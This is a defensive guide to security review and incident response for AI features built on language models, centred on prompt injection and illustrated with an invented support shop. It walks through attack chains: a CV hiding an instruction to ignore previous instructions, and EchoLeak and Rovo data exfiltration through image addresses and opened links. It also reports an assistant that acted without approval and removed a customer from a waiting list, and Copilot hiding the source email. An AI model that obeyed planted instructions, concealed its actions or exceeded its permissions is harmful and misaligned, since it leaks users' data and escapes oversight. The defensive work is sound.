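# Security review and incident response for AI product features

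## How AI features work and why prompt injection has no complete fix

An AI feature is a part of a product in which a language model reads input and produces text or actions, such as an assistant that summarises an inbox or a support desk that answers customers without a human reviewing its replies. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. A company that ships an AI feature takes on two security jobs. Before launch, it reviews the design and attacks the feature to find out what could go wrong. After launch, it has to notice misuse, stop it and repair the damage, which security teams call incident response.

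Security review and incident response are decades old for ordinary software. Language models complicate them mainly because a model does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Anyone who can get text into a model's input can try to exploit this through prompt injection, which is content that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's.

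### What happens in one request

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that reads 5,000 customer emails a day, searches orders, keeps notes on each customer, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $50. When a customer emails about a broken kettle, ordinary code assembles the text that the model will read.

- The system prompt comes first. It holds the developer's standing instructions: how to address customers, when a refund is due, which tools exist. A tool is a function the model can call, such as the order search or the refund.
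- The user message states the task. In a chat product a person types it. Here the shop's code supplies a fixed request to deal with the next email, and attaches the email.
- Retrieval adds documents. The code looks up passages that bear on the email, such as the returns policy, and pastes them in.
- Memory adds the notes that the assistant saved about this customer in earlier sessions.
- Tool results arrive while the work is under way. If the model calls the order search, the code runs it and appends the order record.

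The code joins all of this into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, short units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. Its output can include replies to the customer and tool calls, which are lines in a fixed format that ordinary code recognises and carries out. A model that chooses and makes a series of such calls to reach a goal is an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through its tools, observes the results and tries again until it finishes, while people check on it far less often than it acts.

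Much of the assembled sequence is untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone outside the product team could have written or altered. This includes the kettle email, as well as the saved notes if the assistant based them on earlier emails.

Developers use labels in the sequence to mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, and providers, the companies that supply the models, train them to give some roles more authority than others. But the model processes these labels as input, in the same calculation as the rest of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels matter. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it had assigned to each passage. They then gave the model text whose style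 contradicted its label, and found that it assigned roles by style. Text that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output, and the stronger this confusion was, the more often planted commands succeeded.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and two things that resemble them

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the feature's main user and types the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and never needs to open the product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread mail, one message contains instructions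 to forward tax documents to a stranger, and the agent follows them.

People often call prompt injection "jailbreaking", but jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past the model's rules and obtain output that the provider meant it to refuse. Hallucination involves no attacker. The model generates a false answer, which may sound as confident as a true one.

| What happens | Who causes it | How it might look at the invented shop |
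|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the feature | The shop adds a chat window, and a visitor types commands meant to replace the refund rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who wrote text that the model reads | An email contains instructions to send another customer's order history to the writer |
| Jailbreak | The person using the feature | A visitor talks the assistant into writing abusive material that its provider forbids |
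| Hallucination | Nobody | The assistant promises a 90-day return period that the shop has never offered |

The categories can overlap. An injected instruction can carry a jailbreak, as NIST notes, and a customer who emails a support assistant is arguably both its user and a third party. Organisations also disagree about how broadly to define prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), a report on the risk list of the security non-profit OWASP, also includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Two companies can therefore publish very different counts for the same events, so a review or incident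 log needs to include the definition used.

The same plan should cover hallucination, even though it is not an attack. Syed and colleagues point out that an invented fact can cause a wrong tool call and then affect later steps. A refund for an order that never existed costs the shop $50 whether a fraudster or a hallucination caused it. The investigation differs, though, because only the fraudster's attack leaves hostile text to find.

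### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers who encounter prompt injection for the first time tend to recognise it because it resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates back to the 1990s. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. If a poorly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can make the database run it. NIST describes the underlying flaw in prompt injection as similar, since in both cases data and instructions share one channel.

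*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, warns against comparing the two attacks. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepts that they are similar and illustrates the similarity with an example. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

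Databases have an effective remedy for injection, the parameterised query. The developer sends a command containing a placeholder, and the database interprets the command before inserting the visitor's text as a value. The database therefore cannot read the text as a command, whatever the visitor typed. Processors can protect memory in a similar way by tagging each region with its purpose and enforcing the tag.

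A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It processes both as a single sequence and predicts the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language does not, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they occur. David C describes detecting hostile text, training models to favour the developer's instructions and putting markers around data as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. These measures make attacks harder, but he advises buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims that it stops prompt injection.

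David C proposes treating prompt injection as a case of an older idea, the confused deputy, rather than as code injection. A confused deputy is a component that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. For example, an employee without access to the payroll file might get it printed by a print service that can open every file in the company. Engineers can fix that service by making it check the employee's permissions. But a model reading a mixed sequence has no dependable way to establish who is asking, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

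If nobody can remove the flaw, a team has to make successful attacks less likely and limit what each one can do. It has to plan for whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which at the invented shop means reading order records, sending mail in the shop's name and paying out refunds. The limits need to be in ordinary code, so that they hold whatever the model writes. A named person must then accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the controls. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

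He ends by saying he fears generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built websites on databases without protection, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. The centre later gave similar advice on agents. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it urged sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls.

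### Could a boundary still be built?

David C writes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy, but researchers are trying to build one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can use information from untrusted content without that content being able to change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. Candidate methods include regions of the input that the model cannot treat as instructions, and attention (the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens) that tracks where each token came from.

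One prototype, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), changes how a model represents data at the first step. Every token enters a model as a long list of numbers. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to that list when the token belongs to data, so the same word has one representation as an instruction and a different one as data. The distinction no longer depends on wording that an attacker could imitate. Across several small open models, ASIDE improved the separation of instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points on the researchers' own measure, with little loss of usefulness. The average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The researchers used no attack examples in training, so the method can probably do better. However, a product team that rents a model through a provider cannot make this change itself.

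Others are more optimistic that training and greater intelligence will help models resist injection. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find new injections against its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would withstand manipulation better than a human employee. That is a reasonable hope, since older models fell for cruder tricks than current ones do, but the company does not rely on it for security. The 2026 post compares an agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds and whom some customers will deceive, and recommends hard limits on both. The earlier post on the browser agent calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

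There is also a mathematical limit. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that a model which handles trusted and untrusted text in one shared representation cannot guarantee perfect prevention. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart from the model's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

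P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best conceivable classifier still errs 5% of the time. The rest of the proof shows that untrusted text feeds the same calculation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model against endless rewordings and encodings of one message.

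The theorem has limits. For the deeper layers of a model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it. The lack of a guarantee also does not show how often attacks succeed. And the proof does not cover designs that enforce separation by construction: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention with hard barriers, or an external program that decides which tool calls to allow. Most product teams can build only the external program today.

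*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim that may be true or false, not a command. An agent will reject legitimate refunds if it ignores all such claims and pay out on forged ones if it believes them. This is less of a problem where ordinary code can look up the approval, but many claims in everyday correspondence have no record to check.

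Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested the effect of training against injection in such cases. They gave models an email tool, asked only for a summary of the mail, and counted how often the model sent a reply, which it should never have done. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed the assistant had permission. A version of the same model with extra training to resist injection replied to 88%. The false claim made little difference, since the rates without it were 50% and 85%. The models misjudged how much the user had asked them to do, and the extra training made that worse. The test covered two related open models in one artificial set-up, and other training may do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data as a research problem, and adds "if attainable". A team launching a feature now has to design for a model that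 will sometimes follow injected instructions.

### Vulnerabilities, attempts and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and an attempted attack is someone trying to use it. An incident is an event that harms the product, its users or its owner, or that breaks the rules on who may see or do what. Because models are open to prompt injection, every AI feature that reads untrusted content has a vulnerability, even when no one is attacking it. If a customer's email contains an instruction to pay out a refund, the example shop has had an attempted attack if its assistant ignores the instruction and an incident if the money is paid.

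Confusing flaws, attempted attacks and successful attacks leads to decisions that are too cautious or too lax. UT Austin lecture slides cite EchoLeak, a flaw through which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2025-32711, records a weakness and does not by itself show that anyone stole a customer's data. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail, which describes attempts. OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first on its risk list, as the previous edition did, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean successes reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed attacks, and public records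 cannot show which explanation is correct.

When an incident happens, security teams usually work through six phases. The names vary between organisations, and in practice the phases overlap.

1. Prepare: decide in advance who is in charge, what the feature will log and how to switch parts of it off.
2. Detect: notice that something is wrong and establish whether it is an incident. At the shop the first sign might be a run of $50 refunds to new accounts.
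3. Contain: stop further harm before anyone knows the full cause, for instance by disabling the refund tool while the assistant goes on drafting replies for staff to send.
4. Remove the cause: take out whatever let the attack work, including hostile text that the assistant has copied into its customer notes.
5. Recover: correct the damage, restore the service and watch it closely.
6. Learn: write a post-incident review, an inquiry into what happened, why, and what will change, without blame for individuals.

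Prompt-injection incidents differ most from other security incidents when the team tries to remove the cause. A developer can permanently fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the faulty query. With a prompt injection, the team can delete the email, clean the notes and narrow the tools, but the model that followed the instructions in the email remains vulnerable to another such email.

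## Scoping the review: what the feature reads, what it can reach and what it can do

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the harm from a successful attack depends mostly on what the team has connected to the model. In the scoping part of a security review, the team lists those connections to show where an attacker could get text in and what they would gain by it.

### When to start and who takes part

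The review should start while the team can still change tools and permissions easily, usually when the design is still a sketch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, also starts security work at the design stage. The agencies observe that organisations often grant overly broad permissions during design, such as letting a calendar bot open everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's, or letting an email assistant write to any inbox.

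Broad permissions become harder to withdraw as other systems depend on them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

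A reviewer who first sees such a system a week before launch can recommend splitting up the access, but that may mean rebuilding much of the product. The easier options are a stricter system prompt and a filter (a model or rule that tries to recognise hostile input and sometimes makes mistakes), but neither reduces what the model can reach if an attack succeeds.

David C says that the developers, the security team and the risk owner all need to understand that some risk of injection will remain. All of them belong in the review. The developers know what the code does, and the risk owner can decide that a tool is not worth having. It also helps to invite the people who run the systems the feature will touch. A database administrator can say what an account can open, which is often more than the developers assumed, and support staff know what fraudsters already try by email.

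### Drawing the map

A few lines are enough to map what an ordinary chatbot reads, what it can reach and what it can do. An agent takes longer to map because, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* explains, agents act with delegated authority, keep information between steps and work among documents that strangers may have written. A team can build the map in five steps.

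1. List every input and who could have written or altered it. Include attachments, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls, which the survey recommends handling with the same suspicion as web pages. A record in the company's own database is untrusted content if an outsider can fill in the form that feeds it.
2. List every data store that the feature can read. Write down what its account is able to open, even if the developers intend it to look up much less. Include the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools. The 2026 risk list from OWASP, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this hidden text and to keep secrets out of it.
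3. List every action that the feature can take and whose credentials it uses. Credentials are the keys or passwords with which software proves its identity to another system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so the map should also record on whose behalf the feature acts.
4. List every place where output appears or goes. Emails and chat replies are easy to spot, but images are easy to miss. A model can write an image address with stolen data inside it. If the program displaying the reply fetches the image automatically, it delivers the data to the attacker's server.
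5. List everything that the feature saves, and which later sessions read it. Each item also goes back into the list of inputs, with the name of whoever wrote the text it came from.

The team should get the answers from the code and account settings where it can, because a design document describes only the plan, and developers tend to add permissions while trying to get a prototype working.

### The invented support assistant and its map

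The support assistant at the invented shop, which sells kitchen goods online, illustrates the steps. In the first design, the assistant handles 5,000 emails a day, each in a new session, and no employee sees a reply before it goes out. It searches orders through the support desk's account, which can open every customer's record. It keeps notes on each customer and reads them when that customer writes again. Ordinary code rejects any refund above $50 but does not limit the number of refunds or check that an order exists.

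| Part of the map | What the invented assistant has | What the reviewer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Emails and attachments, the returns policy, order records, saved notes | Anyone can send an email, and customers type the delivery instructions in order records |
| Data stores | All orders and all customer notes | One customer's email can lead to a search of another customer's orders |
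| Actions and credentials | Search orders, send replies and issue refunds, all through the support desk's account | The other systems cannot tell which customer a request is for |
| Outputs | Email to any address, sent in the shop's name | A reply can carry private data out of the company |
| Saved text | Notes on each customer | A hostile instruction can survive into a later session |

Some of these findings would be easy to miss when discussing the feature. The order database contains delivery instructions that any customer can write, so it isn't a fully trusted source. The $50 limit applies to each refund, not to the total. If each of a day's 5,000 emails led to a $50 refund, the shop would lose $250,000. A single email could also cost the shop far more than $50 if it made the assistant call the refund tool repeatedly.

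### The lethal trifecta

A map becomes useful when the team can tell which combinations on it are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a short test for one of them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls it a lethal trifecta when a system combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

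When a feature has all of these, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the model collect the data and send it to the attacker through the outgoing channel. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

The hypothetical assistant reads email from outsiders, can look up customer records and can send replies. An attacker could email it a complaint that includes an instruction to look up another customer and quote their address and recent orders in the reply. The developers might try to prevent this by allowing replies only to the sender's address. That would stop the assistant from sending data to a third party, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker is the sender.

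The test applies to the whole feature, because tools that seem harmless separately can complete the trifecta together. A single tool can also complete it. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes. He also lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found this kind of weakness. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. The invented shop cannot simply do the same, because its assistant has to answer strangers, so it will have to reduce what the assistant can read.

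### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. An attacker who wants a refund has no need to steal anyone's order history. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers such cases as well. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

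- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a database record or an account balance. A session begins with a fresh context window, which contains none of the text from earlier work. Meta says that an agent should not act autonomously if its task needs all three properties in one session. A human has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to validate them.

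The two tests give different results if the invented shop removes the order search and the customer notes and leaves only the email and the refund tool. The assistant then has no private data to steal, so the trifecta no longer applies. It still fails the Rule of Two because it reads strangers' emails, has access to a payment system and can move money. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule's wider coverage and called it the best practical advice then available for building secure agents.

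Meta works through a similar hypothetical case, in which a spam message tells an email assistant to forward the contents of its user's inbox. The developers could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, restrict new messages to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. The first two options don't suit the shop's support desk, which must accept mail from strangers and needs customer data to answer more than general questions. That leaves the shop with controls on what the assistant sends and pays.

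Human approval of 5,000 replies a day would take about 83 hours at one minute per reply, or the full working day of more than ten people. Reviewers would also be under pressure to approve drafts without reading them, and Meta acknowledges that designs that satisfy the rule can fail when someone blindly confirms a warning. The shop therefore has a strong reason to find out which replies and refunds ordinary code could validate.

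### What the two tests leave out

Soon after publishing his approving post, Willison added a reservation. Meta's original diagram marked an agent that combines untrustworthy input with the power to change state as safe, as long as it had no access to sensitive systems or private data. He objected that this combination can still cause harm. Meta's researchers agreed and changed the label to "lower risk". They explained that such an agent should be able to change only things that do not matter for security, as in an isolated test environment, and that the rule is a minimum bar. A team that meets it has ruled out the worst results of prompt injection, provided it classified its systems correctly.

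Memory makes that classification harder. Suppose an attacker's email persuades the invented assistant to save a note reading "this customer is entitled to a refund on request", and a new session reads the note a week later. A reviewer who had classed the notes as internal data would miss this source of untrustworthy input. Saving text does not make it trustworthy, so it should keep its original classification in later sessions. It is unclear from Meta's post whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. It is safer to assume that it does, since the note can affect what the assistant later pays.

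Both tests are also about attackers, but some failures involve none. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes in Australia. Without the user's approval, the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or lesser effects of injection such as misinformation in a reply. A reviewer needs to consider, for each action on the map, what would happen if the model took it for no good reason.

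A more basic complaint is that the most useful agents need all three of Meta's properties, so a strict limit would rule out much of what customers want to buy. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit within the limit, such as background work in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. This limitation doesn't make the test wrong. When the invented shop's assistant fails it, the team learns that the assistant cannot safely run unattended with its present permissions, and which of those permissions to examine.

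### Matching the model's privileges to the writer's

The two tests treat access to private data as something an agent either has or lacks. David C quotes a rule that allows finer distinctions, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company would not give a stranger who emails it access to privileged internal tools, so a model reading the stranger's email should not have that access either.

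A customer may see their own orders and ask for a refund, but cannot browse other people's records or issue the refund themselves. The invented assistant should have the same limits while it handles that customer's email. It could search that customer's orders and submit a refund request, but a person or system outside the assistant would decide whether to pay. Even if the attacker's email completely deceived the model, a search for another customer's address would not return it.

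The rule requires the shop to know who the writer is. Senders can forge the address an email appears to come from, so an address alone may not justify opening even one customer's record. The assistant may also read a customer's email, a courier's tracking message and an old note in the same session. Under a strict reading of the rule, it would then have only the privileges that all three writers share, which may be too few to do the job. The developers would then have to divide the work so that one part of the system reads a stranger's text and a different part has the access.

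### Checking the map against published lists

A team that draws its own map can overlook a whole category of risk. Published lists are a good way to catch such gaps, and OWASP maintains two that apply here. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 covers models used as components of software. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, covers models that take actions. The invented assistant writes text and takes actions, so its reviewers need both lists.

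The table below sets the twenty entries beside the parts of the map. Several could fit in more than one row.

| Part of the map | LLM applications list, 2026 | Agentic applications list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack; insecure communication between agents |
| Data stores | Sensitive information disclosure; data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the indexes used for retrieval) | No separate entry |
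| Actions and credentials | Excessive agency | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution |
| Outputs | Misinformation; hidden context exposure; improper output handling | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| Saved text | No separate entry | Memory and context poisoning |
| Easily missed by the map | Supply chain; unbounded consumption | Supply chain; cascading failures; rogue agents |

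The last row shows what the lists add to the map. The map records what data flows through the invented assistant, but it leaves out supply-chain risks, such as who built the software that reads attachments. It also leaves out unbounded consumption, such as someone sending very long emails to run up the shop's bill for the model. The lists can also make a finding already on the map more precise. OWASP attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The assistant has excessive permissions because it can access every order, and excessive autonomy because it can pay refunds without review.

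The ranking of the entries is a weaker guide. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' votes with recorded incidents for the first time. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort them into categories. Wilson said the ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the experts' vote and one-quarter to the incident data.

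The expert vote and the incident record often disagreed. Prompt injection came first because of the vote. According to Invicti, the gap was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and finished seventh. Weighting the two sources differently would have changed the order. Both warrant caution, because experts may give too much weight to the attacks they study, and vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in software that many organisations use. An in-house support assistant that invents a returns policy is unlikely to appear in one. The fictional shop might well lose more to wrong answers than to attackers, so it should rank its risks by what its own assistant can do.

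*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its entries to a known case. For example, it links memory poisoning to an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant. These cases help a team that doubts whether a risk is realistic, though some, such as EchoLeak, are vulnerabilities rather than known incidents.

The six national agencies organise risks differently, by where in an agent's design and operation they arise. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It has five categories:

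- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in building the system, such as checking a permission at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts like the one at the gym, as well as manipulation by an attacker.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread.
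- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action.

Accountability is the most useful addition for the invented shop. Every action runs through the support desk's account, so an investigator could struggle to tell the assistant's refunds from those made by human staff. The OWASP lists have no entry devoted to that problem, and applying the trifecta or the Rule of Two wouldn't reveal it.

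The agencies also take a stricter position than OWASP, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether simpler automation would work. A $50 refund is arguably low-risk, but a database of customers' home addresses would be hard to treat as non-sensitive. The shop could follow much of this advice by using an ordinary web form for order tracking and routine returns, and keeping the assistant for questions that need a written answer.

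None of these documents can replace the map, because none of them describes this particular product. A team could tick "prompt injection" after adding a filter to incoming email and never learn that delivery instructions reach the model by another route. One weakness can also appear under several names. An email that obtains an undeserved refund involves prompt injection, excessive agency, goal hijack and tool misuse, so a reviewer who counts ticked boxes would record four problems where the shop has one poorly restricted tool. It works better to draw the map first, then note where each entry applies on it or why it does not apply. The agencies recommend using OWASP's material in this kind of exercise, along with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

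The team also has to update the map when the product changes. In one of the agencies' scenarios, which closely resembles the invented shop, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the invented shop later connects its assistant to a courier's tracking service, it will add another company's text and a new set of credentials, so the team should update the map and repeat the tests before switching the connection on.

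## Checking the design: limits that hold even when the model is fooled

The map shows what an attacker could reach through the model. The reviewer then has to establish what would stop the attacker if the model obeyed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. Meeting this standard requires deterministic controls, which are limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs.

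A reviewer can test a deterministic control without running the model. The reviewer uses the feature's own credentials to make the tool call an attacker would want, then checks whether the code rejects it. At the invented shop, the reviewer could request a $50 refund on an order that does not exist. In the first design, the tool pays the refund, even if the system prompt tells the assistant never to request one like it.

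### Whose authority the feature acts with

An AI feature needs its own account, not shared with any person or other program, with only the permissions its task requires (least privilege). This keeps a fooled model out of systems its task doesn't involve and lets an investigator tell its actions from everyone else's. A reviewer can check this with a permission list exported from each connected system and a log entry showing a refused request. The control usually fails because developers borrow an existing account for convenience when building a prototype, as the invented shop did with the support desk's account, and nobody replaces it before launch.

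Least privilege for the account isn't enough when a feature serves many people, because an assistant that answers every customer needs access to every customer's orders. Code therefore has to enforce the rule described earlier, that the model's privileges drop to those of the person it is serving. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user might trick a furniture retailer's chatbot into returning someone else's order. The attempt fails if the customer has to enter credentials before the action, or if code limits the session to one customer's data.

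Reviewers should check where the customer's identity comes from. If the model fills in the customer number when it calls the order search, an attacker can get it to fill in a different one. The number has to come from a signed-in session that the model cannot alter. The invented shop has only an email address for the customer, so its code could send a sign-in link to that address and release order details after the customer uses it.

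Customers' data also mixes in less obvious places, such as the search index used for retrieval, saved notes and stored copies of earlier answers. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that recalls one user's health data in another user's session. A good test is to plant a distinctive word in one dummy customer's records, then search for it from another dummy customer's session. Separation often fails because retrieval searches everyone's documents, and the model reads the wrong ones even though the system prompt tells it to use only the right ones.

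Permission checks don't stop an attacker from getting data through a user who is allowed to see it. In the two product flaws described next, the assistants read only what the signed-in employee could open. The harm came from the data leaving the company, so a reviewer also has to check outgoing traffic, links and images.

### EchoLeak: a chain of failed controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak, the single-email flaw mentioned earlier. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

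*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email sat in an employee's inbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into an image address, which the employee's program fetched without a click. The attack got past every control Microsoft had placed along this route.

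| Link in the chain | What failed | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches Copilot | A classifier looked for prompt injection, but the email read like an ordinary business request to a person | No filter would have caught it dependably |
| The email joins internal documents in the model's input | Nothing kept outsiders' text apart from confidential files | Code that leaves outside email out of any session that reads such files |
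| Copilot writes the attacker's link | A filter removed links written in one notation and missed another valid notation | Code that finds the destination of every link and deletes unapproved ones |
| The chat window loads the image | It fetched remote images automatically | A window that never fetches remote images named in model output |
| The request leaves the company | The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address on request | An approved list without services that forward requests |
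| The employee sees nothing odd | Copilot obeyed an instruction not to mention the email | A list of sources that code compiles and displays |

Any of the first four measures in the table would have stopped the automatic leak, while the last would only have helped someone notice it. Reddy and Gujral also propose wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to obey commands inside them. They call this a hard separation, but it works only if the model follows that instruction, and the experiments on role confusion described earlier give little reason to expect that it will.

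Blocking images alone would have been a real improvement, since the employee would have had to click a link, but attackers can still exploit that. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email led the assistant to gather data from the inbox and hide it in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links at all, a blunt remedy that many products could tolerate.

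### Atlassian Rovo: a setting that did not bind the assistant

EchoLeak exploited gaps in Microsoft's controls. A finding about Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, involves a setting that administrators could reasonably have misunderstood. Rovo works across Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores a company's documents. Organisations can switch off its web search.

On 5 August 2026 the security firm PromptArmor reported that turning off web search in Atlassian's Rovo did not cut it off from the web, because Rovo kept the tool that opens web pages. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Following the instructions, Rovo collects tickets and documents, adds their contents to an address on the attacker's site and opens it. Nothing checked whether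 Rovo had composed the address itself, and no one had to approve the request. A user who returned to the chat later saw suggested ticket updates and no trace of the leak.

PromptArmor says it reported the bypass to Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number, followed up and heard nothing more. The Hacker News (2026) presents the bypass as a single firm's claim and includes no statement from Atlassian about it. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. It found no evidence in the disclosures that anyone had used the technique against a real organisation.

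Atlassian did respond to a related report from the security firm Varonis, which found that a crafted link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo with one click. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 bounty. Varonis got the data out through Rovo's research agent, which can browse any website. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, the audit trail looked like ordinary research. Varonis advises customers to disconnect integrations they don't use and to keep legal, personnel and incident-response material where Rovo can't access it.

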